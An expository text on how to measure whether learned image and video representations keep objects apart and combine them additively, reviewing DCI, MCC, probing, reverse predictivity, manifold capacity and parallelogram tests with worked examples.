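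Large angles also arise by chance in codes with many dimensions. Two random directions typically miss a right angle by about 8 degrees in 50 dimensions and by under 3 degrees in 500. An angle of 85 degrees between two cubes is therefore unremarkable unless the angle between random directions, or between the same cubes in an untrained encoder, is clearly smaller. If an object's direction changes from place to place, its subspace needs more dimensions, and the smallest angle to another object's subspace will tend to shrink.

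### The vote and the three DCI scores

Kim and Mnih's own measure avoids the missing-factor problem. They hold one factor fixed, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and find the coordinate that varies least. A majority vote then predicts the fixed factor from that coordinate, and the score is how often the vote is right. The measure has nothing to tune except the sample sizes, which answers another of their complaints about the 2017 test, that its result could depend on the optimizer and the number of training steps.

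For objects, the tester holds one object still and changes the rest of the scene. If the code represents only four of five cubes, with one coordinate each, no coordinate represents the fifth, so the vote's accuracy can't exceed 80 percent. But the vote depends only on which coordinate varies least, not on how much other objects affect that coordinate. In the strongly overlapping code, one coordinate varies slightly less than the other when A is held still, and the order reverses when B is held still, so the vote is perfectly accurate, as the classifier is.

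DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, measures the size of such overlaps. The tester trains a regression or a random forest to predict each factor from the code and records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. Let R_ik be the importance of coordinate i for factor k, and let p_ik be its share of that coordinate's total importance. With K factors, the disentanglement of coordinate i is

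D_i = 1 + Σₖ p_ik log p_ik / log K

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D averages these scores, giving more weight to important coordinates. Completeness measures compactness by applying the same formula to each factor across the coordinates, and informativeness measures explicitness by the accuracy of the predictions.

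Testing for object disentanglement with D_i requires adding up the importances of each object's properties before applying the formula, with K as the number of objects. Without this step, a coordinate that mixes the red cube's horizontal and vertical positions equally scores only 0.70 for ten position factors, although it encodes only the red cube. With it, the coordinate gets the correct score of 1. Completeness is less useful here because an object may legitimately need many coordinates.

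The measures disagree about the worked codes, which all have two objects. The figures assume no noise, independent positions and moves of equal size:

| Code | Frame-difference probe | Vote | Angle | D | Lower R² of the two state probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | 100% | 100% | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| Mild overlap | 100% | 100% | 77° | 0.53 | 1 |
| Strong overlap | 100% | 100% | 11° | 0.01 | 1 |
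| One object missing | 100% | 50% | Undefined | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45° | 50% | 50% | 90° | 0 | 1 |

D distinguishes mild overlap from strong overlap, but it gives a perfect score to the code with a missing object and the lowest possible score to the rotated code. The angle and the two R² values together distinguish every pair of cases except separate and rotated coordinates, which D distinguishes.

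DCI scores depend on the type of regression used. Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes in which two or four coordinates held identical copies of a factor. With a lasso regression, which has an L1 penalty, completeness was a perfect 1.0 in both cases because the regression used one copy and dropped the others. With a random forest, it was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. On pure noise, the lasso version gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3 because some weights were larger than others by chance. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend random forests as the best all-round choice, although they take much longer to run and need careful tuning.

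### Testing one coordinate, then removing it

Most measures evaluate coordinates one at a time. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes two problems with this. One is that the same coordinate can be the best match for two factors. Suppose one of two coordinates predicts both colour and shape with 75 percent accuracy and the other is random noise. Measures that pick the best coordinate for each factor then use the first one twice. Mahon and colleagues instead match all the factors at once, giving each a different coordinate and making the total mutual information (how much each coordinate reveals about its factor) as high as possible.

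The other problem is that a measure that checks coordinates separately would miss information that they carry only jointly. Suppose two binary coordinates are independent and each is 1 half of the time, and a factor is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two coordinates together determine the factor, but either one alone gives no information about it.

Their first measure, single-neuron classification, is how accurately the matched coordinate predicts its factor without the rest of the code. If a is the accuracy and r is the accuracy expected by chance, the score is

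max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r))

Their other measure, neuron knockout, is the accuracy of a small neural network that uses the whole code minus the accuracy of one that uses every coordinate except the matched one. Both measures should be high in a disentangled code with one coordinate per factor.

| Model and images | Neural network, whole code | Linear classifier, whole code | Single-neuron score | Accuracy lost in knockout |
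|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, flat shapes | 89.4% | 46.2% | 24.8% | 39.9 points |
| β-VAE, three-dimensional shapes | 99.8% | 79.0% | 19.9% | 8.0 points |
| PartedVAE with some labels, three-dimensional shapes | 88.9% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 41.8 points |

The middle row is striking because the β-VAE is a standard method for producing disentangled codes, yet removing the coordinate that supposedly represents a factor barely affected the network's predictions. Most of the information was therefore also available in other coordinates. Mahon and colleagues also interpret the large gap between the neural network and the linear classifier as a sign that information is spread nonlinearly over several coordinates. Some of that gap may have a simpler cause, since a linear classifier can be poor at sorting even a single coordinate into many categories if the relationship is curved.

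Across three datasets, the single-neuron score correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on new combinations of shape and size, compared with 0.72 for knockout and at most 0.57 for the older measures. Its lead was much smaller on the three-dimensional shapes alone, where completeness reached 0.82. Most models did little better than guessing on the other two datasets, so the evidence comes mainly from a few models and one dataset.

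Knockout penalizes redundancy as well as entanglement. If two coordinates hold identical copies of the red cube's position and nothing else, removing one does not reduce accuracy, even though the code is perfectly disentangled by the subspace definition. Mahon and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with fault tolerance, since a network that stores all its information about a factor in one neuron loses that information if the neuron fails.

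Each object needs more than one coordinate, so it makes more sense to test blocks of coordinates. The tester can use one set of frame pairs to assign each coordinate to the object that changes it most. Two networks are then trained on other frames to predict the red cube's position, one from the red cube's block and the other from the remaining coordinates. If the code has separate neurons for each object, the first network succeeds and the second fails. If both succeed, the code either mixes the objects or stores the red cube twice. The test still depends on the axes, so it would also count a rotated code as entangled.

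### Codes with more coordinates than factors

The example codes have as many coordinates as objects, but real codes are usually much longer. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested common measures on such codes. They computed the codes directly from known factors instead of training an encoder, so any misleading score had to come from the measure. Most of the experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

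Their most relevant result is for codes in which every coordinate is a linear mixture of all the factors. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten. It should have stayed low, because such a code is as entangled with 50 coordinates as with five. A likely reason for the rise is that a few of the many random mixtures happen to be dominated by one factor, and the regression relies on those.

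The encoders for object videos produce codes with many more coordinates than factors. The cubes code has 50 coordinates for ten position factors, or five per factor. The codes for the realistic videos have 500 coordinates, which is about 17 per factor even if each of the five cubes needs six numbers for its position and orientation. A D of 0.8 on such a code would be weak evidence that the cubes are disentangled.

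Extra coordinates can also lower a score unfairly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. It was the most popular measure in Joshi and colleagues' review, appearing in 25 of 62 papers. When they gave each factor its own group of coordinates, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 with ten. Every factor was still fully recoverable, none of the groups overlapped, and D correctly stayed near 1.

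D and completeness can also be high when a code is missing factors. Joshi and colleagues proved that if a code represents some factors perfectly and omits the rest, both scores approach 1 as the sample grows, because an omitted factor has no importance in either average. Their accounts of the experiments are inconsistent. One reports perfect disentanglement with nine of ten factors lost, while another describes a steady decline. R² falls predictably to the share of factors that remain, which is a good reason to report it next to D. It can't replace D, since a linear regression recovers the factors equally well from separate and from mixed coordinates.

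Small samples make the problem worse. With only two samples per coordinate, MCC was 0.83 for a code of random noise. MCC matches each factor with the best of many coordinates, and with enough coordinates, one will correlate with the factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable with fewer than ten samples per coordinate, so a code with 500 coordinates needs at least 5,000 frames. D rose only moderately on noise, and R² stayed near zero. But Carbonneau and colleagues found D above 0.3 on noise even with 20,000 samples and eight coordinates, so a large sample isn't always enough. The two results for D may differ because a stronger penalty removes more of the chance weights.

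Objects in a video often move together, and this correlation can also distort disentanglement scores. As the correlation between factors grew, MCC approached 1 for a code that mixed them, while D fell close to zero with only moderate mixing. Evaluation scenes with independently placed objects avoid this problem, even if the training videos contain collisions.

Joshi and colleagues advise calculating every measure on a random code with the same number of coordinates, samples and factors. A deliberately entangled code is a more demanding comparison for disentanglement. The tester can take the true positions of the cubes from the simulator, multiply them by a random matrix to get 50 numbers per frame, and calculate D for this mixture. If the mixture scores 0.7 and the learned code scores 0.75, the learned code is hardly more disentangled than the mixture, though 0.75 looks high on a scale from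 0 to 1.

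## Measuring how much of the code the objects account for

A state probe can recover every cube's position perfectly even when those positions are a tiny part of the code's contents. Suppose ten coordinates store the horizontal and vertical positions of five cubes, and 490 others vary just as much in unrelated ways. The probe gives the other 490 zero weight and gets an R² of 1, although the positions account for only 2 percent of the code's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that such a result is little evidence of how an encoder organizes a scene, because any sufficiently wide network can produce it without training.

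### Why wide random networks are readable

Their argument is about random features, which are functions of the image with randomly drawn parameters that nobody trains. If a factor depends smoothly enough on the image, it equals a weighted average over all the features that could have been drawn. A network contains only a sample of these features, but the sample average approaches the full one as the network gets wider, much as a larger poll gets closer to the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe recovers k factors with a total mean squared error of at most ε if

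width ≥ k K² B² / (ε δ)

Here K is the largest absolute value a feature can take, and B limits how complicated each factor is as a function of the image. With ten factors and K = B = 1, a width of 1,000 gives a 90 percent chance that a probe with an error of 0.1 exists. Halving the permitted error doubles the width needed.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a tester with a few hundred frames will find this probe. B may also be very large for a small object in a cluttered scene. Whether a particular encoder is wide enough for this to matter therefore has to be tested, and an untrained baseline of the same width helps.

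### A stricter standard

Kutluozen and colleagues call an encoder a linear world model of some factors if its code is a linear function of them plus a small remainder:

e(x) = W z(x) + μ + r(x)

The vector z(x) contains the factors, transformed to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. W is a matrix of weights, μ is a constant, and r(x) is a remainder uncorrelated with the factors. The average of ‖r(x)‖² must be at most σ² times the sum of the squared entries of W. That sum is the variance the factors contribute, so σ² is the maximum ratio of remainder variance to factor variance.

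A code that the objects fully account for need not be disentangled. The strongly overlapping code, with moves along (0.45, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.45), can be a perfect linear world model with σ² = 0. The three diagnostics below measure how closely a code follows the factors, so they can't replace the angles and other measures of overlap.

### Predicting the code from the scene

The first diagnostic, reverse predictivity, turns the state probe around. The tester takes the true positions from the simulator, fits a linear regression from them to every coordinate of the code, and calculates on held-out frames

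reverse R² = 1 − (average ‖code − prediction‖²) / (average ‖code − mean code‖²)

This is the share of the code's variance that a linear function of the positions explains. A linear world model scores at least 1 / (1 + σ²), while the 500-coordinate code above scores 10/500, or 0.02. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used the same idea to compare vision networks with monkeys' brains. Predictions worked equally well in both directions between two monkeys, but not between monkeys and networks.

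When only the cubes' positions vary in a simulator, the unexplained variance must come from nonlinear functions of those positions, such as whether two cubes touch, rather than from the background.

A low score can also mean that the code spreads its variance over too many directions for ten numbers to explain much of it. A linear function of ten numbers can vary in at most ten directions, so reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the ten largest principal components. In general,

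ceiling = (v₁ + … + v_r) / (v₁ + … + v_d)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the principal components from largest to smallest, r is the number of linearly independent factors, and d is the number of coordinates.

The tester can repeat the regression for each cube, using only its two position coordinates and a ceiling with r = 2. If the cubes' positions are independent, the five shares add up to the total, and a cube that the encoder ignores gets a share of zero.

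For object identity, the regression predicts the difference vector from the label of the changed object. For example, when the strongly overlapping code is repeated over 50 coordinates at a noise level of 0.1, the frame-difference probe is almost always right, but identity explains only 20 percent of the variance of the difference vectors. The most that one direction could explain is 21.6 percent, so identity reaches 93 percent of this ceiling. Identity is the largest single influence on these vectors, but most of their variance is noise spread over the other directions. Both the raw score and the share of the ceiling are worth reporting.

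### Checking the leading directions

Spectral concentration measures whether the code's main directions follow the factors. The tester finds the principal components on the training frames, keeps the first r, divides each by its standard deviation, and calculates reverse R² for them. Since all r components now have the same variance, the score is the average share of a component's variance that is linear in the factors. The tester keeps ten components of the code for the positions of five cubes, but only four components of the difference vectors for their identity, because four numbers are enough to determine which of five labels applies.

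Keeping many more components lowers the score of any code with some leftover variance, because the rescaling gives even tiny leftovers full weight. Kutluozen and colleagues give the example of a nearly exact linear world model with three factors, which scores above 0.95 with three components and below 0.30 with 64.

### Changing the visual style

For the third diagnostic, the tester renders scenes in two styles, trains a probe on one and tests it on the other. A probe that relies on the look of one style should fail on the other. Kutluozen and colleagues first subtract each style's average code, so that the test depends on directions in the code and not its overall offset. They report the correlation between predicted and true positions because the scale of the codes also differs between styles.

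For the cubes, the second style could have a wooden table, softer light and patterned cubes. The same test applies to the frame-difference probe, with pairs from both styles. The probe's labels must mean the same thing in both styles, so the second style can change the cubes' texture but must keep their colours recognizable.

### A simulation with a known answer

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on points in a square, each with two factors. They passed the factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to small neural networks. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two factors through a linear readout. Half of the training setups included strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

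The random networks' state-probe R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100. At a width of 1,024, that measure couldn't distinguish the three kinds of network at all:

| Network | State-probe R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | State-probe R² outside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | Close to 1 | 0.996 |
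| Random weights | 1.000 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

In the last column, the training and test data differ in region instead of style. The probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points farther out.

Weight decay probably helps because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes a large weight, so penalizing large weights encourages the network to put the factors in its leading directions. Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling removes most of the difference between the two trained networks, because the ceiling corrects for variance outside the leading directions, and that is where the networks differed. The network without weight decay had a ceiling of about 0.80 and nearly reached it.

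Reverse R² separated the networks most clearly at this width. The random network's 0.2 is still higher than the idealized theory predicts, since the share of variance the factors explain should approach zero as unrelated variance grows. A likely reason is that a linear function of the two factors already explained about 25 percent of the variance of the input cosine features, and the random network may have preserved much of that variance.

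### Scenes with six objects

The main experiment with realistic encoders uses SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene is drawn with the same layout in an underwater style and a Western style, with 10,000 images per style. DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, turns each image into a summary vector with 768 coordinates. The factors are the positions of the six objects, two numbers each.

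| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| State-probe R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| State-probe R², cross-validated penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, underwater style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration, 12 components | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style, patch average | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation in the other style, patch average | 0.65 | 0.23 |

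The first two rows show how much a fixed penalty can lower the R² of an untrained baseline, whose codes vary little. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled that R². The last two rows use the average of the image patches' vectors instead of the summary vector.

Pretraining clearly adds something beyond random weights, but the positions account for less than a fifth of the summary vector's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues place the encoder between a random network and a linear world model. They wouldn't expect most of a general-purpose encoder's code to represent factors that someone chose afterwards. Within the DINOv3 family, state-probe R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 between the smallest and largest models tested, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

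Raw pixels are a stronger baseline than the untrained network. On images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the state probe reached an R² of 0.995 and the reverse R² was 0.17, almost the same as for the pretrained summary vector. Averaged over both styles, pixels reached 42 percent of their ceiling, the summary vector 31 percent and the patch average 47 percent. A ninefold lead over random weights is therefore weak evidence that the encoder represents positions more prominently than the image itself does.

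The style test supports pretraining more strongly, because the gap between the pretrained and random encoders was as large after the style changed as before. But a correlation ignores errors of scale. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions on half of the new style's images, the summary vector's R² in that style was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The test also failed to separate some other encoders from their untrained versions. For CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, the correlation was 0.34 when the weights were pretrained and 0.31 when they were random.

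Every person and animal in SVG-World also moves within its own lane, so position alone identifies each object. In an earlier image set, where two cartoon faces could appear anywhere, state-probe R² stayed below about 0.45 for every factor, even with the pretrained encoder. Good results on the six-object scenes therefore don't show that a linear probe can keep track of objects that swap places.

### When the untrained network scores higher

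On simpler images, the untrained encoder can score much better on reverse predictivity. The comparison below covers dSprites (the black-and-white hearts, ovals and squares from the early disentanglement tests) and MPI3D (rendered images of an object on a robot arm).

| DINOv3-B/16 | State-probe R², pretrained / random | Reverse R², pretrained / random | Share of the ceiling, pretrained / random |
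|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The random encoder's codes effectively varied along only two or three directions, and simple factors such as position account for much of the variation in such plain images. So an encoder that stays close to the pixels can score high without learning anything. Dividing by the ceiling reverses the order on MPI3D but not on dSprites.

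Reverse R² also depends on how the tester writes down the factors. An angle can be a single number or a sine and a cosine, and a category such as shape can be left out or entered as a set of yes-or-no columns. Kutluozen and colleagues compared two pretrained encoders with their random versions on three simple datasets. In two of the six comparisons, the choice of format changed which version had the higher reverse R².

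The same problem would arise for the block scenes. Giving each of the five blocks 25 yes-or-no columns, one per grid cell, lets its contribution to the code vary in any way with its position. But those columns contain 120 independent numbers, more than the code's 50 coordinates, so the ceiling is 1 and is no longer useful. It makes sense to choose the format before seeing the scores and to publish it with them.

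### Small shares that matter

Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration are linear and depend on variance, so they can give low scores to codes that represent the factors faithfully. For example, if a code uses a curve to represent a cube's position, a linear function of the position explains only part of the code. Kutluozen and colleagues list curved, sparse and low-variance codes, along with superposition, as cases that their measures underrate. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) offers a supervised probe for curved codes, but the probe might need tens of thousands of examples for large models.

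Low-variance parts of a code can still affect a network's answers, which is a serious objection to treating variance as importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two properties of a list of 32 binary numbers: an easy one, the value of one number, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 percent. Yet shifting the code along the hard property's direction reversed the network's answers about that property and left its other answers unchanged, so the network was using that 5 percent.

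Properties that were rarer or that the network learned later also accounted for less variance. A cube that rarely moves in the training videos could therefore account for a small share of the code's variance even if the model tracks it perfectly.

Still, a probe that relies on directions with almost no variance deserves suspicion. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that regression without a penalty gives such directions too much weight. Along each principal component, the regression weight is

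weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, a cost on squared weights. Suppose a component has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 with a cube's position. Its weight is 10 without a penalty and about 0.1 when λ/n is 0.01. A component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 keeps a weight of about 0.5 in both cases.

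In a small transformer, an unpenalized probe had about one fortieth of the squared error of a ridge probe, but changing the code along the unpenalized probe's directions barely affected the output. Changing it along the ridge probe's directions did affect the output, though these weren't simply the directions with the most variance. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction that worked best for people's birth years had a variance of 3.83, while the largest principal component had a variance of 25,570. For object positions, it is worth using a ridge penalty and reporting the variance along the probe's direction next to its R².

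### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to tell classes apart. The codes of each class form a cloud of points, which neuroscientists call a manifold. The tester projects all the clouds onto n random directions and checks whether a linear classifier can still separate them. If N* is the smallest n at which it usually can and P is the number of clouds, then

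capacity = P / N*

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the upper and lower limits of this measure. If every cloud shrinks to a single point, capacity is 2, because by Cover's theorem a classifier can usually separate two points per dimension. If each cloud consists of M unrelated points, the classifier has to separate each one, and capacity is only 2/M. In AlexNet, an image classifier, capacity for object classes rose from about 2/M at the pixels to ten times that in the last layers, but it hardly rose in an untrained version.

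For the frame-difference test, each cloud would contain the difference vectors of one cube, and the classifier would separate the five clouds into two randomly chosen groups. With 100 pairs per cube, the random baseline is 0.02. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends capacity to regression, so it would also be usable for positions.

Measuring capacity can reveal learning that test accuracy doesn't show. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers in settings that ranged from barely changing the internal features to changing them a lot. Test accuracy improved throughout this range, but capacity grew more when the features changed more. In the most extreme setting, though, a linear probe did much worse on image classes that the network hadn't trained on.

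Probes and capacity disagree most clearly in a language model. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had Ministral 3 8B solve 256 nested true-or-false expressions by writing out one step at a time. For each step, they sorted the model's internal codes by whether the correct answer was true or false. With 128 codes in each class, random points would need about 128 dimensions, for a capacity of 0.016.

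Capacity for a step's answer peaked just before the model wrote the answer down, then fell to near the random baseline, but probe accuracy stayed above 90 percent over the next two steps. Capacity rose again when a later step depended on the answer, even if the model had to write asterisks in place of its working.

The two measures can disagree because training a probe selects the best direction among thousands, while a random projection treats all directions alike. A probe can easily find an answer that takes up one low-variance direction, but other variation obscures that answer in a random projection. Chun and colleagues describe this as a difference between retention, meaning that the model still has the answer, and readiness, meaning that the answer is in a convenient form for the next computation. In their view, the probe detects retention and capacity measures readiness. They suggest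 that the model rotates finished answers out of its working space.

Rotating the code doesn't change capacity, so rotation alone can't explain the drop. The answer must have become smaller relative to the other variation, or harder to separate in some other way. A model may still be able to use information when capacity is low. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the hard property also accounted for a small share of the variance, but the network's last layer still decoded it without error.

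## Testing whether object codes combine in new scenes

Every object can be easy to read from a code even if the code represents each new arrangement as unrelated to the old ones. The smallest example has a red cube and a blue cube, each on the left or right of a table. In scene A, both cubes are on the left. In B, only the red cube is on the right, in C, only the blue cube is on the right, and in D, both are on the right.

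### A code with one coordinate per scene

Suppose the encoder gives each whole scene its own coordinate, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), C is (0, 0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 0, 0, 1). A state probe reads the positions of both cubes perfectly. The sum of the second and fourth coordinates is 1 when the red cube is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. The sum of the third and fourth coordinates gives the blue cube's position in the same way.

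If we train the red probe only on A, B and C, the fourth coordinate is zero in every training scene. Training therefore can't give that coordinate a useful weight, and the probe's output for D is just its intercept. In a ridge regression, this intercept is the average training label. The red cube was on the right in one of the three scenes, so the probe outputs 0.33 for D and wrongly places the cube on the left. The same error occurs for the blue cube.

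The frame-difference probe exposes this code better. Red pushes give the difference vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and blue pushes give (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Both classes average (½, ½, ½, ½), so any weighted sum has the same average for red as for blue, and no threshold can separate the two classes. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four pushes correctly. It can do so by thresholding the sum of the second and fourth coordinates, which is 1 for both red pushes and 0 and 2 for the blue ones.

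A small change to the code lets it pass the frame-difference probe. Suppose the first coordinate stores the red cube's side when the blue cube is on the left, the second stores it when the blue cube is on the right, and the third stores the blue cube's side. Scenes A, B, C and D become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The third coordinate changes with every blue push and never with a red one, so the frame-difference probe scores 100 percent. But the second coordinate is 0 in A, B and C, so a red probe trained on those scenes doesn't learn to use it and fails on D again.

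Splitting the pairs by scene reveals the failure in both codes. If every pair that includes scene D goes into the test set, the frame-difference probe gets both test pairs wrong on the first code and does no better than chance on the second.

### Additive structure

These two codes lack additive structure. If a scene has k parts and part i has the value cᵢ, a code is additive when

e(scene) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

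where the vector u₁(c₁) depends only on the first part's value, and so on. Moving the red cube from left to right then always adds the same vector, wherever the blue cube is. For the four scenes this means that

B − A = D − C, or equivalently B − A + C = D

A code passes the test if its values for the four scenes form a parallelogram, so that B − A + C equals D. The strongly overlapping code, in which moving red adds (0.45, 0.55) and moving blue adds (0.55, 0.45), passes exactly. If A is (0, 0), then B − A + C is (1, 1), which is also the code of D. The code with one coordinate per scene fails, because B − A + C is (−1, 1, 1, 0), which is a distance of 2 from D, while any two scenes are only 1.41 apart.

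The table compares four codes. The third column shows what a red probe outputs for D after training on A, B and C with a very weak penalty on squared weights. The correct output is 1.

| Code | Frame-difference probe | Red probe's output for D | Distance from B − A + C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong overlap | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Separate objects, rotated by 45° | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| One coordinate per scene | 75% | 0.33 | 2 |
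| Red's coordinate depends on blue | 100% | 0 | 1.41 |

The frame-difference score doesn't predict the other two columns. It is perfect for one code that combines and one that doesn't, and it is lowest for a code that combines perfectly. Rotating a code doesn't change whether it has additive structure, because that structure doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

With more objects and positions, the tester can estimate each vector u by regression and calculate reverse R², with a yes-or-no column for every value of every part. The result needs a baseline, because a code without any additive structure can still get a high value. For the code with one coordinate per scene, reverse R² is

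k(n − 1) / (nᵏ − 1)

when there are k parts with n values each. That is 0.67 for the two cubes, and 0.18 for two parts with ten values each.

Testing the regression on scenes it wasn't fitted to is safer. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, do this for sentences, words and film viewers. They leave out one item, estimate a vector for each attribute from the rest, and add up the vectors for the missing item's attributes. Then they check how close the sum is to the item's real code and whether the real code is the sum's nearest neighbour. As a control, they repeat the procedure with shuffled attributes. For the cubes, each item would be an arrangement. The code with one coordinate per scene clearly fails, because its prediction for D is closer to the codes for B and C than to the code for D.

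### COAT and the pixel baseline

Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022) used the parallelogram as a test for objects in *COAT*. They used CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of simple solid shapes, with varied background colours. In each of 1,600 test cases, scene B is scene A with some objects added, and scene D is scene C with the same objects added in the same places.

Raw pixels pass this test almost perfectly when no object hides another. Subtracting image A from image B leaves only the new objects, and adding them to C gives D. Pixel arithmetic also works for the flat blocks on a grid, where an image is a background plus one patch per block. An additive code for those scenes may therefore not be a result of training. Xie and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only scenes with strong occlusion, where pixel arithmetic gives a visibly wrong picture.

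They also scored a code only if it passed three checks. In each check, B − A + C has to be closer to the code of D than to the code of a decoy significantly more than half the time. The first decoy has a missing or different object, the second has one wrong attribute, such as colour or material, and the third is the image that pixel arithmetic produces. The attribute decoy is needed because an encoder that ignored colour could still form perfect parallelograms.

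The score is

1 − (distance from B − A + C to D) / (average distance from B − A + C to a random image's code)

The score is 1 for a perfect parallelogram. It is 0 when there are many scenes and each has its own coordinate, because D is then exactly as far from the prediction as an unrelated scene is. A second version replaces the distance with the angle between B − A and D − C, which ignores the size of the change. As a check, Xie and colleagues tested a plain list of all the objects' attributes and a random linear mixture of that list. Both scored 1, although the mixture is entangled.

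| Code | Distance score | Angle score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, little occlusion | 97.2% | 73.2% |
| Pixels, strong occlusion | 75.5% | 36.3% |
| Slot Attention | 48.6% | 21.5% |
| Slot Attention, duplicate slots removed | 60.7% | 31.2% |
| Slot Attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| IODINE (a slot model) | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| MoCo v2 (contrastive, no slots) | Failed a check | 14.1% |
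| Auto-encoder and β-TC-VAE (no slots) | Failed a check | Failed a check |

Xie and colleagues tested all the learned codes under strong occlusion. Slot Attention's masks matched the true objects almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 95.5 percent, yet its code scored far below raw pixels. Much of this gap arose because the model often used two slots for one object and its unused slots contained arbitrary leftovers that its decoder hid. After Xie and colleagues used the decoder to remove the duplication and the leftovers, the model beat raw pixels by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The original low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the slots that hold objects are additive, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the whole code without the decoder.

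### Readable features without additive structure

COAT tests finished models, so it can't show where additive structure comes from. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the training data instead. They took two properties at a time, such as colour and shape, with n values each, and trained an image classifier from scratch on k combinations per value. With n = 10 and k = 2, for example, the classifier would be trained on 20 of the 100 combinations and tested on the other 80. One linear layer predicted each property from a shared code. To measure the networks at their best, they chose the training checkpoint that did best on the test combinations.

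With three values per property and two combinations per value, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Accuracy on handwritten digits in new colours dropped by about 78 percent. More images of the same combinations hardly helped. In a version with only one combination per value, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 percent lower with four times as many training images.

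More varied combinations did help, and the code changed as the share of possible combinations in the training data grew:

| Share of combinations seen | Properties readable by a linear probe | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 80% accuracy | None | Chance |
| 25–75% | Up to 100% accuracy | Beginning to appear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% accuracy | R² above 0.8 | Over 90% on most datasets |

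The middle row matters most for probing. Probes trained on all the combinations, including ones absent from the network's training data, decoded both properties perfectly. The network's own output layer, trained on only some of the combinations, failed on many of the others. A state probe trained on a random sample of frames would not have revealed this problem.

The networks in the last row also had fewer and probably easier combinations left to generalize to, so the experiment doesn't prove that additive structure caused their better results. Uselis and colleagues do prove that if a code is exactly additive and the values' vectors are as independent as they can be, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every other combination right. For example, the difference between the codes for a red square and a red circle is the same as the difference between those for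 a blue square and a blue circle. But the combinations have to connect all the values. If red and blue appear only with squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only with stars and hearts, the combinations don't determine what a red star's code should be.

These networks learned from labels, so the thresholds in the table may not apply to an encoder that learns from unlabelled video. The distinction between more data and more varied data still applies. The object videos in the earlier comparison of training-set sizes probably added new arrangements along with new frames, so we can't tell from the rise in scores which of the two helped.

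### When readouts have to transfer

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study linear state probes that each classify one property. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they prove that, under certain conditions, these probes can work on new combinations only if the code is additive and different parts shift it in perpendicular directions.

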